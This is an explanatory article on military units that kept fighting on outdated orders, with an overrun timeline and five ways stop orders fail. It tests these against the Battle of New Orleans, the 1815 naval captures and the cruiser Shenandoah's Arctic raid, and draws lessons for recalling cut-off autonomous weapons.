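# Cut-off military units acting on outdated orders, and what they teach about recalling autonomous weapons

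## How does a unit come to act on an outdated order?

Military units have sometimes gone on fighting after their war ended, or after their own commanders cancelled the mission. In one week of June 1865, the crew of the Confederate cruiser *Shenandoah* burned 22 American whalers near the Bering Strait and captured two more, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute's *When the Civil War Came to Alaska*. The captain was following his instructions to destroy the New England whaling fleet. But General Robert E. Lee had surrendered in Virginia two and a half months earlier, and the Confederate president was already in prison, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War*.

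Those instructions had become an outdated order, meaning one that someone is still carrying out although the situation that justified it has changed or its issuer has withdrawn it. The *Shenandoah* was also a cut-off unit, meaning a unit, crew or machine that currently cannot exchange messages with its commander. The two conditions often occur together, but either can occur alone. A unit with a working radio can act on an outdated order because nobody has called it or because it does not trust the caller. Many units also lose contact for an hour or a day while their orders stay current. The longest cases involve holdouts, soldiers who stayed in the field after their side had surrendered. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, did not give himself up until 1974.

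Machines can be cut off too. An uncrewed vehicle is in a state called lost link when it no longer receives its operator's signals. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. If such a weapon loses its link, then like a cruiser in the Arctic, it has instructions that nobody can change for the time being.

### Why units carry authority to act alone

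Armies mostly let units act without a fresh order, though forbidding this could in principle stop them from acting on outdated ones. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), its manual on how commanders direct their forces, gives the reasons. No single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with them all. The leader on the spot often has a better view of events and may not have time to ask permission. So the commander states the result he wants and leaves the method to the subordinate.

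The idea is Prussian in origin. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena, reformers began to work out a style of command later known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", and the German army wrote it into its drill regulations in 1888. Slow communications were part of the case for it. The US Army's 1905 field regulations required commanders to avoid detailed instructions, stress the objective and leave the means open whenever an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way.

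Delegation on this scale depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which lets subordinates act when their orders no longer fit or they lose contact. The American version may include the purpose, the key tasks for the whole force, and the "end state", meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Subordinates may improvise only to achieve the commander's intent.

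The manual's model is Ulysses S. Grant's letter to William T. Sherman of April 1864. Grant asked Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him, get as far into enemy country as he could and damage the enemy's war resources, and left him "free to execute it" in his own way. A statement like this helps a subordinate recognize success, but it helps him much less if the war ends before he succeeds.

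The US Army requires subordinates to act on their commander's intent. They must use their initiative when they have no orders or when their current orders no longer apply, and they must depart from unsuitable orders if they cannot reach their commander. The manual's main example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever looked German or Italian, rather than spend hours trying to regroup. The highest enemy estimates put their strength at ten times the real figure. This worked very well in battle, but it is hard to see how anyone could have called those groups off that night. The authority to act without contact is most useful when contact fails, but the commander cannot withdraw it then.

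Initiative corrects many outdated orders, including some that are already outdated when they arrive. Roger McDermott, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes the case of Aleksandr Svechin, a Russian officer who took over a rifle regiment in August 1915. Higher headquarters ordered Svechin to stay forward and support the flank of a neighbouring corps. By the time the order reached him, the situation had changed and he had already been withdrawing for hours. He kept withdrawing, and division headquarters reprimanded him. When he confronted his division commander, he learned that the commander approved of what he had done. The headquarters had issued the reprimand largely to protect itself in its dealings with another formation.

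Svechin could tell that the order was outdated because the situation had changed in front of him. But a war ends in a capital or at a negotiating table, and someone in a trench or on a ship at sea may see no sign of it. Mission command assumes that the subordinate often knows the situation better than headquarters does. With a ceasefire, headquarters knows more, and even a cut-off officer with excellent judgment lacks the information needed to recognize it. Matthew Corbett, also writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes giving drones a machine-readable form of commander's intent to fall back on when jamming cuts the link, which would leave them with the same problem.

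### Ceasefire, armistice, surrender and peace treaty

The news that ought to stop a unit can take several legal forms, and they ask different things of the soldier who hears it.

A ceasefire is an agreement or order to stop fighting, which may be temporary and need not end the war. The term has no universally accepted definition, according to the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), and the parties settle what it covers each time. A ceasefire agreement should normally give the date and hour it takes effect, the area it applies to, and the activities it permits and prohibits. The terms can be narrow in time, as in the 2004 Darfur ceasefire, which ran for 45 days and could be renewed, or in area, as in the 2018 Yemeni agreement, which centred on the city of Hodeidah and three ports. One side can also declare a ceasefire alone, according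 to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Cease-fire*.

An armistice is a formal agreement between belligerents to suspend military operations, usually from a stated time. According to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an armistice may be local or general, and the state of war continues under it. If the text sets no duration, either side may resume fighting at any time after giving the warning that the armistice requires. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law restricts the word to a suspension across the whole theatre of war. Lawyers and diplomats also disagree on the meaning of "ceasefire". According to the ICRC casebook, the term came into use after the Second World War, taken from the military opposite of "open fire", and in law it means only the immediate effect of an armistice, truce or capitulation. UN mediators use it for all such agreements.

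In a surrender, a force or a state stops fighting and puts itself in the enemy's power. Which forces it covers depends on who surrenders. Lee surrendered only his own army in April 1865, while other Confederate forces were still in the field. A peace treaty ends the war itself, but the American Red Cross' *Ceasefires and IHL* (2025) explains that ceasefires, truces and armistices do not (IHL is international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war).

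A cut-off soldier who hears of a ceasefire learns that the shooting should stop, perhaps for 45 days and perhaps only in another province. He can reasonably keep his weapon and position and assume that his mission will resume. If he hears that his whole side has surrendered, he cannot reasonably do any of these things.

### Four moments and the overrun

Four moments matter in every case: the situation changes (*t*₁), someone issues a stop order (*t*₂), the order reaches the unit (*t*₃), and the unit obeys it (*t*₄). A stop order is often called a recall when it tells a force already on its way to stop its mission or return.

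The overrun is the time between the moment a force should have stopped and the moment it did. Where a government collapses or a mission loses its point, the force should ideally have stopped at *t*₁, and the overrun is the sum of three delays:

*t*₄ − *t*₁ = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂) + (*t*₄ − *t*₃)

The delay is the time someone takes to decide on and send the order, plus the time in transit, plus the time the unit takes to believe the order, understand it and act. Smithsonian magazine gives the dates for the *Shenandoah*. Lee surrendered on 9 April. On 19 June, 71 days later, the Confederate agent who had bought the ship wrote to warn its captain, which is the nearest thing to a stop order in the story. It was another 44 days, on 2 August, before a British vessel gave the crew news they could not doubt, and the captain disarmed the ship at once. The total delay was 71 + 44 + 0, or 115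 days.

The 44 days do not measure how fast the letter travelled, because the news of 2 August came from the British vessel. Starting the overrun at Lee's surrender is also a judgment, since Lee surrendered one army and not the Confederacy. The length of an overrun does not measure harm either. The *Shenandoah* made its last capture on 28 June, 80 days after Lee's surrender, and took no more ships in the remaining five weeks of its overrun.

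The overrun is calculated differently for a negotiated ceasefire, because the parties choose the hour, *T*, at which fighting must stop. The overrun is then *t*₄ − *T*, or zero if the unit stops before *T*. For example, two governments might sign at noon on Monday and set the ceasefire for noon on Wednesday, 48 hours later. A patrol that obeys the order immediately has no overrun if the order arrives 30 hours after the signing, and an overrun of 12 hours if it arrives after 60.

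Negotiators can therefore give the slowest messenger more time by setting *T* later. Some peace agreements take effect some time after they are signed, and the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs advises mediators to encourage each side to brief its commanders and troops on what the agreement requires. But unless the parties agree otherwise, the fighting can go on until *T*. In the same guidance, the department warns that long delays before a ceasefire begins can damage trust in the whole peace process.

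Another way to shorten an overrun is to give the unit expiring authority, which is permission to use force that ends at a set time, place or event unless the commander sends a renewal, a message extending it for a further period. Under an ordinary order, a unit that hears nothing carries on, but under expiring authority it has to stop when the permission ends, so no recall needs to get through. The weakness is that a broken radio or an enemy jammer can halt a unit whose mission is still needed.

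### Five ways a stop order fails

A stop order can fail at any point between *t*₁ and *t*₄, and it does so in one of five ways:

- Nobody sends it, perhaps because the headquarters that should have done so no longer exists.
- Someone sends it, but it never arrives.
- It arrives, and the unit does not believe it.
- The unit believes it but reads it as compatible with the old order, for example as a truce on some other front.
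- The unit understands it and does not obey.

A unit can reasonably doubt an order to stop fighting, because a false one is one of the most useful messages an enemy could send. A careful unit therefore insists on authentication, which means checking that a message comes from someone entitled to send it. A stricter check keeps out more forgeries but is also more likely to reject a genuine order that arrives in an unexpected form. Units can also misread an order, often because of how the ceasefire agreement was drafted. The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs lists ambiguous wording among the causes of ceasefire violations and notes that violations can restart the war.

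The cases, from the War of 1812 to the Iran ceasefire of April 2026, can be sorted by these five failures, though a single case may show more than one. This is useful because the remedies differ. A better radio helps when orders do not arrive, but not when a soldier thinks the orders he hears come from the enemy.

Acting on an outdated order is different from disobeying or misreading one that is still valid. A gun crew that shells the wrong village has misread a valid order, and a platoon that refuses to attack has disobeyed one. The usual answers to both are more training and firmer discipline. But a unit acting on an outdated order is often doing exactly what its commander told it to do, so firmer discipline may only keep it fighting longer. A unit that understands the stop order and fights on is harder to classify, because it is disobeying the new order while still carrying out the old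 mission. Anyone planning a ceasefire has to allow for such units as well as those that never got the message.

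## Was the Battle of New Orleans fought after the war was over?

On 8 January 1815 a British army attacked the American lines below New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men in little more than half an hour. British and American negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent 15 days earlier, but nobody on the battlefield knew. The battle is now the standard example of soldiers dying after a war because news travelled slowly.

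The Battle of New Orleans is a poor example of troops fighting because they hadn't heard the war was over. The War of 1812 did not end until 40 days after the battle, and the British commander had written orders to keep fighting even if he heard that negotiators had signed a treaty. Some fighting did take place after the peace, mostly at sea, but it is much less famous.

### The battle and the treaty

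The fighting around New Orleans began the day before negotiators signed the peace treaty. *The Staff Ride Handbook for The Battles of New Orleans*, a US Army study guide by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Dale (2015), lists four separate actions between 23 December and 8 January, starting with an American attack.

Major General Sir Edward Pakenham reached the British army on Christmas Day and planned the last of the four engagements. His main force would cross 650 yards of open ground towards Andrew Jackson's line, while a smaller force would cross the Mississippi, capture an American battery and turn its guns on the defenders. The river crossing ran late and moved far fewer men than intended, but Pakenham went ahead with the main assault and was killed in it. He had some 5,400 men against 4,000 Americans, according to the introduction to The War of 1812 Magazine's *Instructions to Major-General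 Sir Edward Pakenham for the New Orleans Campaign* (2011). Other counts are as high as about 8,000 British and 5,700 Americans. The British had 291 killed, 1,262 wounded and 484 captured or missing. The Americans had 71 casualties, including 13 killed.

Under the terms of the Treaty of Ghent, the war was not yet over when Jackson won at New Orleans. Article 1 provided that hostilities would cease as soon as both parties had ratified the treaty. Article 11 made the treaty binding only when both had ratified it without alteration and exchanged the ratifications, which they had four months to do in Washington. The introduction to the US National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, on the same page as the treaty's text, still repeats the popular version that Jackson's victory came after "the official peace".

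Britain ratified the treaty within days, but the United States could not do so until the document had crossed the Atlantic. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, puts the exchange of ratifications at 11 p.m. on 17 February 1815, 55 days after the signing and 40 days after the battle. On 8 January, no order to stop fighting was on its way to either army, because neither government had yet committed to stop.

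The British orders were still arguably outdated in a looser sense, because the reason for them had gone. Dale describes the Gulf campaign as an attempt to win a decisive victory that would improve Britain's terms in negotiations already under way. By 8 January the negotiators had fixed the terms. They had also agreed in Article 1 to return nearly all territory taken during the war, including any "which may be taken after the signing of this Treaty". So they expected the armies to keep capturing places after the signing.

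This argument has two weaknesses. The treaty could still have failed in Washington, and a British army in New Orleans would then have mattered a great deal. The duty to return territory also covered only what one party had taken "from the other". The War of 1812 Magazine lists among Britain's aims a challenge to the legality of the Louisiana Purchase, by which the United States had bought the region from France in 1803. A government that took this view might have argued that New Orleans was not American territory and so did not have to be returned. Historians disagree about whether Britain would have tried this. Pakenham's instructions suggest it would not have, since they gave him no authority to promise the inhabitants independence or a return to Spain, and the minister who wrote them expected that a peace might put the city back under the United States.

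### What London had told its commander

Earl Bathurst, the Secretary of State for War and the Colonies, sent Pakenham a secret letter on 24 October 1814, two months before the peace treaty was signed. It addressed a case that earlier instructions had not covered. Pakenham might hear during operations that negotiators in Europe had signed preliminaries of peace and sent them to America. Bathurst advised him not to suspend hostilities until he had official information, brought by a duly authorized person, that the President had ratified them.

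The letter, which The War of 1812 Magazine prints in full, thus specified which event would end Pakenham's authority to fight and what kind of messenger he should believe. Until then, he was to treat the end of the war as doubtful. He was not to miss a chance of "signal success", risk serious loss for a small advantage, or let the hope of peace lead him to endanger his army.

A faster ship would therefore not have stopped the battle by itself. If one had reached Pakenham on 7 January with a true copy of the treaty, he would still have been under orders to carry on until he heard from Washington. He could have used the warning about serious losses as a reason to wait, as a more cautious general might have, but that would have been his own choice.

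No ship was nearly fast enough anyway, since a stop order that left Europe on the day of the signing would have had to cross the Atlantic in 15 days. The army's report on the battle, printed in the Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, took 57 days to reach Bathurst in London. Pakenham's successor, Major General John Lambert, wrote it on 10 January, and it arrived on 8 March.

In February the same army, under Lambert, besieged Fort Bowyer, which guarded the entrance to Mobile Bay. The garrison surrendered on 12 February, five days before ratification, so this too was a wartime capture, though Article 1 obliged Britain to return the fort with its original guns. News of the signing arrived within a couple of days, and the British gave up their plan to move on to Mobile. Bathurst's instructions did not require them to stop, but they would probably have to return anything they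 captured, so there was little to gain that would justify the risk.

British boats did fight on the Georgia coast after the war had ended. Theodore Roosevelt describes the fight in his 1882 history of the naval war, in the chapter Scriptorium published as *Concluding Operations*. Boats from two British ships, the *Erebus* and the *Primrose*, went up the St. Mary's River and turned back with 30 casualties. Roosevelt dates this to 22 February, five days after ratification. Official word of the peace reached the two captains on 25 February, so the news had taken eight days to arrive from Washington.

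### A timetable for giving ships back

The negotiators knew that warships in distant seas would go on capturing each other for months. Captors normally shared the proceeds from a ship once a prize court had approved its capture, so late captures would lead to claims and quarrels. To deal with these, Article 2 set a time limit for each part of the world, counted in days from ratification. Either side had to return any vessel it took after the limit for that region.

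| Where the capture took place | Days allowed | Return due if taken after |
|---|---|---|
| Coast of North America from 23°N to 50°N, and out to 36°W | 12 | 1 March |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, British and Irish Channels, Gulf of Mexico, West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| North Sea, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| South Atlantic as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
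| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| Rest of the world | 120 | 17 June |

This is in effect a table of how long the negotiators expected news to take. Their estimate for the American coast was about right, since the news reached the British ships in Georgia in eight days and the limit was 12.

The war ended everywhere on 17 February. Article 2 begins by requiring both governments to immediately send out orders to cease hostilities, and its time limits concern only who keeps a captured ship. A captain in the Caribbean who learned of the ratification on the fifth day had no permission to keep attacking for the remaining twenty-five. People often misread the article as a licence to keep fighting. The Captain's Clerk, a naval history website, says the state of war continued until thirty days after the British Parliament and the American Congress had ratified. It is wrong about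 both the thirty days and who ratified: the Prince Regent ratified for Britain, and the President, with the Senate's consent, for the United States. Negotiators might one day set staggered end times for the fighting itself when drones are involved, which would be a different arrangement.

Fixed dates are easier to apply than a rule that depends on what each captain knew. A prize court could settle a case from the date and the ship's position, both recorded in the logbook, without deciding whether a captain had heard a rumour of peace or believed it. But Article 2 left crews some reason to avoid the news, because it made no exception for a captor who already knew of the peace. The general law on notice governs whether such a captor had acted lawfully in attacking at all.

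Article 9 of the same treaty does depend on notice. Both governments promised to end their wars with Native American nations immediately after ratification, provided that those nations also stopped fighting once notified of it. Those nations had not signed the treaty, so the negotiators could hardly hold them to a date in it.

### The captures of 1815

The frigate USS *Constitution* had left Boston in December. On 8 February her captain, Charles Stewart, stopped a merchant ship whose master told him that negotiators had signed a treaty at Ghent. Later that day he stopped a Russian brig carrying two Americans with newspapers that reported the same thing. According to Sea History (2015), he decided to continue his cruise because he had no official word. American Battlefield Trust's *USS Constitution* adds that the two governments had not yet approved the treaty. Stewart believed the reports,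 which were true, and correctly concluded that they did not oblige him to stop. Bathurst had given Pakenham the same rule, that a signed treaty did not end the fighting until it was approved.

Twelve days later, Stewart captured two British warships, the *Cyane* and the *Levant*, near Madeira. The war had been over for three days, and no ship could have reached him from Washington in that time. Roosevelt, working from Stewart's letter, puts the *Constitution* 60 leagues (about 180 nautical miles) from Madeira, while the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Constitution vs HMS Cyane and HMS Levant* puts the fight about 100 miles east of the island. Both positions are far east of 36°W, so the 30-day limit applied and the Americans could keep the ships.

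The United States kept only one of the two ships. On 11 March a British squadron surprised Stewart at Porto Praya in the Cape Verde Islands and retook the *Levant*. That was day 22 of the same 30-day limit, so the United States had no claim to her return under Article 2. The *Cyane* escaped and reached America in April.

| Ship captured | Date in 1815 | Place | Days after ratification | Days allowed |
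|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyane* and *Levant* (British) | 20 February | Near Madeira | 3 | 30 |
| *St. Lawrence* (British) | 26 February | Off Havana | 9 | 30 |
| *Levant*, retaken by the British | 11 March | Cape Verde Islands | 22 | 30 |
| *Penguin* (British) | 23 March | Off Tristan da Cunha | 34 | 90 |
| *Nautilus* (East India Company) | 30 June | Sunda Strait, off Java | 133 | 90 |

The American sloop *Hornet* captured the *Penguin* near Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic. The island lies at about 37°S, a little further south than the Cape of Good Hope, so the limit there was 90 days rather than 60, though the capture was within both. The Americans destroyed the *Penguin* because she was too badly damaged to keep. Headliners Foundation's *First-Hand Reports of the U. S. Hornet’s Adventures* (2018) reprints newspaper reports from 1815, one of which confirms that the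 *Hornet*'s crew had still heard nothing of the treaty on 12 April, day 54.

At the end of April the *Hornet* itself was nearly captured after the war had ended. A much larger British ship, the *Cornwallis*, chased it for almost two days, and the *Hornet*'s crew threw all but one of their guns overboard to get away. Britain could have kept the *Hornet* if the *Cornwallis* had caught it, because it was south of the equator and the 90 days had not run out.

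By Roosevelt's figures, the naval actions with the *Cyane* and *Levant*, the *St. Lawrence*, the *Penguin* and the *Nautilus* killed at least 55 people, counting both sides. All of these actions took place after the treaty had taken effect, whereas the Battle of New Orleans was fought before it did.

The regional limits were a better guide to when news would reach a port than to when it would reach a particular warship. Stewart's crew learned of the ratification on 28 April, when they put in at San Juan, Puerto Rico, according to the USS Constitution Museum's *Porto Praya Interlude* (2015). That was day 70, in a region where the limit was 30 days. A warship raiding enemy trade kept away from the places where news arrived. One midshipman aboard, who saw his chances of glory and promotion disappear, called the ratification "the most unwelcome news that I ever received".

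### What the captain of the *Peacock* knew

Only the *Nautilus* was outside the limit. The American sloop *Peacock*, under Master Commandant Lewis Warrington, met her on 30 June in the Sunda Strait, between Java and Sumatra. Java is south of the equator, so the limit had expired 43 days earlier, on 18 May. Even the 120 days allowed for the most distant seas had run out on 17 June.

This was also the only one of these captures in which the attacker heard about the peace before attacking. The *Nautilus* was a small brig belonging to the East India Company, which governed much of British India, and her captain, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, had just received official confirmation of the peace. The *Peacock* approached under British colours. Boyce suspected nothing and sent an officer across in a boat to pass on the news, and the Americans seized the boat and its crew. They did the same to a second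 boat that came out from the shore.

Warrington maintained that the officer, a purser named Bartlett, did not mention the peace, but Bartlett swore that he did, before the Americans sent him below. Boyce then called across to ask whether the *Peacock* knew that the war was over. Warrington later wrote that he took this for a trick to let the brig escape under the guns of a nearby fort. He ordered Boyce to haul down his flag, Boyce refused, and the *Peacock* opened fire. Seven people on the *Nautilus* died and eight more were wounded, including Boyce. The *Peacock* suffered no damage.

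Roosevelt accepts that Warrington did not know of the peace when the two ships met, but finds it impossible to believe that Bartlett never mentioned it. The historian Matthew Brenckle writes in the USS Constitution Museum's *A Parting Shot* (2015) that the prisoners claimed to have President Madison's proclamation as proof of the peace, and that Warrington hesitated but wanted a fight. Some later writers, citing his officers' journals, hold that he knew of the treaty even before he met the *Nautilus*. The safest conclusion is that someone told him before he fired and that he either did not believe it or did not want to.

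Warrington had some reason to be suspicious. The message came from the enemy, whose ship it would have saved, and he was flying a false flag himself at the time. But in those waters, anyone who could have told him about the peace was probably British, so if he had refused to believe any enemy report, he would have stayed at war until he got home. Roosevelt objects that he could have checked the report at very little risk. The *Peacock* was more than twice as strong as the brig, and Warrington could have held her at close range while he did so.

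Warrington returned the *Nautilus* the next day, as Article 2 required. Boyce lost a leg, and the article provided nothing for him or the rest of the crew. An American court of inquiry later cleared Warrington of wrongdoing.

Roosevelt compares this with a British case in which the captain certainly knew of the peace. In mid-March, three weeks after the *Erebus* received official word of it, the ship met an American gunboat carrying dispatches to the British admiral off Georgia. The British captain ordered the gunboat to send a boat across. When the American commander tried to explain his mission, the British fired muskets and then their main guns until he surrendered. Nobody was hurt, and the British captain apologized and let the gunboat go.

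## Why did the Shenandoah go on burning ships after the Confederacy fell?

Both governments survived the War of 1812 and could order their ships to stop. The Confederate government collapsed in the spring of 1865 without making peace, while its last cruiser, the *Shenandoah*, was in the Pacific. According to Smithsonian magazine, the crew didn't know that June that the war had ended. But they had read in a newspaper that Lee had surrendered, and they captured another 22 ships afterward.

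### An expedition against the whalers

The plan to attack American whalers came from two Virginian naval officers, John Mercer Brooke and Robert Carter, who had served on a US scientific expedition and learned there where the whalers hunted. Carter took the idea to James Bulloch, the agent who bought cruisers for the Confederate navy in Britain. William Whittle, the ship's first lieutenant, recalls in *The Cruise of the Shenandoah* (1907) that they set it out in a letter as a general plan, which the captain would have to adapt as he went. Whittle mentions no date or event that would end the captain's authority to attack.

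Bulloch secretly bought a British merchant steamer, the *Sea King*, which left London on 8 October 1864 with papers for Bombay. Near Madeira the ship took on guns and officers from a second vessel and became the *Shenandoah*, under James Waddell. He began with 42 men on a ship that needed about 150, and recruited many of the rest from the vessels he captured.

Waddell took 38 ships over the whole cruise. He destroyed 32 and released six on bond, which meant their owners promised to pay the Confederacy the ships' value after the war. The bonds would be worthless if the Confederacy lost.

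Waddell made 13 of the Shenandoah's 38 captures before Lee surrendered on 9 April 1865. He made the other 25 after Union troops caught Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, on 10 May. He captured nothing between 1 April, when he seized four whalers in the Caroline Islands, and 27 May, when he seized one in the Sea of Okhotsk. He took the remaining 24 ships from 22 to 28 June, burning 20 and bonding four. The Geophysical Institute's figure of 22 burned that week is too high, because four of the cruise's six bonds date from that week.

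### News from captured ships

The crew got most of their news from the ships they captured. In *The Final Gun*, the historian Dwight Hughes (2015) reconstructs that week from the officers' journals and Waddell's notes, which the US government later printed in the official records of the two navies. William Temple, a seaman, mentioned another report, from a Hawaiian brig, in a sworn statement. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, sent copies of the case papers to Washington in *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*.

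| Date in 1865 | Source of the news | What the crew learned | Captures still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | *William Thompson*, whaler | Lincoln's assassination; Lee's surrender, in newspapers up to 22 April | 22 |
| 22 June (repeated) | *Milo*, whaler | The captain said the war was over but had no document to prove it | 21 |
| 22 June (repeated) | *Jireh Swift*, whaler | The captain thought the war was still going on but that the South would eventually yield | 19 |
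| 23 June | *Susan Abigail*, trader | Lee's surrender again, in newspapers up to 17 April; a proclamation by Davis that the war would go on | 18 |
| Early July | Hawaiian brig | Lee's surrender and Lincoln's assassination again | 0 |
| 2 August | *Barracouta*, British merchant ship | All Confederate armies had surrendered and Davis was a prisoner | 0 |

The officers disagreed about whether to believe the first newspapers. Whittle wrote in his journal that he did not believe "one single word" of the report about Lee. The surgeon, Charles Lining, found it hard to dismiss because the papers printed the official letters between Lee and Grant. A midshipman, John Mason, concluded that there must be some truth in it.

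The newspapers from the *Susan Abigail* contradicted each other. Some reported that Lee had surrendered, and others that he had joined another Confederate army in North Carolina and fought an indecisive battle there. They also carried the proclamation in which Davis, who had left Richmond for Danville, Virginia, promised to carry on the war with renewed vigour. Hughes writes that few Southerners saw the proclamation and that those who did mostly ignored it, but the *Shenandoah*'s crew took it seriously.

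Waddell captured seven more whalers over the next three days. He made his last eleven captures on 28 June. He took one ship that morning, then found ten together near the Bering Strait, where several had stopped to help a ship that ice had holed. He approached under an American flag and took all ten.

Accounts differ on when Waddell saw the news, partly because the ship crossed the 180th meridian after the first two captures and the crew logged 22 June twice. Writers also treat the two sets of newspapers as one. Whittle's memoir puts the *William Thompson* and the *Susan Abigail* on the same day and dates it 13 June, probably a misprint for 23 June. Some popular accounts give 27 June, which cannot be right because the crew had burned the *Susan Abigail* several days earlier. That date also makes it look as if Waddell took eleven ships the day after reading the news, when he had five days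 to consider it.

### Did Waddell know enough in June to stop?

Waddell had received no order to stop, only news, and most of it came from people whose ships he was about to burn. A whaling captain had every reason to say the war was over, whether or not he believed it.

The newspapers also did not report the end of the war. When they went to press in April, Davis was still free and several Confederate armies were still in the field. The last Confederate general on land, Stand Watie, surrendered on 23 June, the day Waddell captured the *Susan Abigail*. Waddell could have believed everything the newspapers reported about Lee and still seen no conflict with his orders. Whittle failed differently, because he did not believe the report.

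Some prisoners doubted the news too. Two men from the *Susan Abigail* told Whittle to put little trust in the papers, and then joined the crew. Whittle later argued that the eight men who enlisted from the whalers that week could not have thought the war was over. Their enlistment is weak evidence because, according to Temple, the officers usually put prisoners in irons and then offered freedom and good wages to anyone who would join.

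The case that Waddell should have stopped begins with the date of Davis's proclamation. Whittle remembered it as Davis's answer to Lee's surrender, but Davis issued it in early April, before Lee surrendered. It showed that Davis had meant to go on fighting after losing Richmond, but not what he would do after losing Lee's army as well. An officer could have worked this out by comparing the dates. He could also have considered that the newest newspaper on board was two months old and that almost all its news was bad for his side.

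Waddell could also have asked someone neutral. Temple describes meeting a British ship, the *Robert Downs* of Sydney, while the first two whalers were still burning. The *Shenandoah* flew a Russian flag as she chased the British ship, and her crew claimed she was a Russian warship before letting it go. Temple doesn't mention anyone asking for news. Hughes writes that the next group of whalers included a French ship and a couple of Hawaiian ones. The neutral ships might not have had fresher news, but Waddell accepted a British captain's word at once in August.

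Waddell, the Shenandoah's captain, doubted whether the war was still going on, and he could have bonded every ship he captured instead of burning any. The owners would have kept their vessels, and the Confederacy would have had a claim to the bond money only if the war was not over. But he used bonds mainly to get rid of prisoners, sending almost 800 of them to San Francisco on the four ships he spared. Bonding every ship would have made the raid less effective, since the whalers could have gone on hunting and warned the rest of the fleet.

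In November The Spectator, a British weekly, wrote that by "reliable" information Waddell no doubt meant information he chose to rely on, which seems fair. The magazine also repeated Northern reports that the whalers had set out only after clear news of the peace. This is harder to believe, because Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* (2020) mentions no newspaper from the captured ships dated later than 22 April.

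Waddell's movements after 28 June are hard to interpret. He turned south the next day, although about 60 American whalers were still in the region and a captured mate who had guided him to the fleet protested that he could find as many ships again. Waddell said he was worried about the ice and about an enemy warship trapping him. The ice was real, but Hughes doubts the fear of a warship, because word of the attacks could not yet have reached the American coast, and suggests that the bad news may have made Waddell nervous. But according to Whittle, the crew then sailed down the coast hoping to catch steamers running between San Francisco and Panama, which Waddell would hardly have planned if he thought the war was over.

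In June, Waddell probably believed that the South was losing but still fighting. He had good reason to check, but there is no sign that he tried.

### Bulloch's stop order

In his letter of 19 June, Bulloch explicitly ordered Waddell to stop destroying American property, end all offensive operations, pay off his crew and look after their safety. William Seward, the American secretary of state, passed on a full copy in *Mr. Seward to Mr. Adams*.

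The letter would have answered most of the doubts of late June. It came from Bulloch, who was on Waddell's own side. He named the generals who had surrendered, including the commander west of the Mississippi, and reported that Davis was in prison and that European governments no longer recognized the Confederacy as a party to a war. He also mentioned a letter of October 1864, which Waddell had with him, for its advice on disposing of the ship. That reference would also have helped show that the new letter was real, since an enemy forger was unlikely to know about the earlier one.

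The Confederates had no way to deliver the order themselves. On 20 June James Mason, their diplomatic representative in England, asked the British foreign secretary, Lord Russell, to let British consuls pass it on at Nagasaki, Shanghai and the Sandwich Islands (Hawaii). Russell agreed on 22 June, the day the crew read the first newspapers, and included Britain's colonial and naval authorities as well. But the Colonial Office did not send copies to its governors until 12 July, two weeks after the last capture.

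Nobody sent the Shenandoah a stop order until 19 June, and the order was then sent to places where the ship never called. Waddell had left the Caroline Islands in April and did not enter another port until he reached Liverpool in November. Mason doubted that the letter would reach Waddell, but thought it necessary to record the attempt.

The order could not have saved any whalers, even with a better list of ports, because Bulloch wrote it only nine days before the last capture. An earlier British circular about Confederate ships shows roughly how slow the channel was. It left London on 3 June, and the Colonial Secretary's Office in Hong Kong published it 59 days later, on 1 August. According to the New Zealand Gazette's *International Policy & Provincial Orders*, the government in Wellington published it on 13 September, after 102 days. At the same pace, the circular of 12 July would have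 appeared in Hong Kong in early September and in Wellington in late October.

By then part of the stop order was outdated. Bulloch's letter told Waddell he could enter any port to disarm and that the law would protect his men there. In August the Foreign Office heard from Washington that the *Shenandoah* had gone on attacking ships after learning of Lee's surrender, and suggested withdrawing the offer. On 7 September the Colonial Office ordered its governors to detain the ship, by force if necessary, but still to hand over the letter. A governor who obeyed would have given Waddell a promise of safe disarmament while seizing his ship.

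### Why the crew believed the *Barracouta*

On 2 August the *Shenandoah*'s crew chased and boarded the *Barracouta*, which had left San Francisco 13 days earlier. The boarding officer, Irvine Bulloch, asked for news of the war. The *Barracouta*'s captain replied, "What war?" and said it had been over since April.

Whittle writes that the crew could not doubt the news because it came from an Englishman. Unlike the whaling captains, he was neutral and was not trying to save his ship. He also had recent newspapers confirming it. The crew could not reconcile this news with their mission, because the other armies had surrendered too and Davis was a prisoner.

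Waddell accepted the news although it was unofficial and came from nobody with authority over him. Bathurst had told Pakenham in 1814 to wait for a duly authorized messenger, and by that rule Waddell should have gone on fighting. But the rule works only if a government still exists to send the messenger. Waddell first received official word three months later, from a British naval lieutenant at Liverpool.

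According to the ship's log, all attempts to destroy American ships or property would "cease from this date". Whittle had the guns taken off their mounts and stowed in the hold, partly as a precaution against a charge of piracy. Waddell had held a naval commission from a government that other states recognized as a belligerent, which gave him the right to capture enemy ships. Without that government, any further attack would be piracy, punishable by hanging. The officers realized that most of their captures in the Arctic might already count as piracy.

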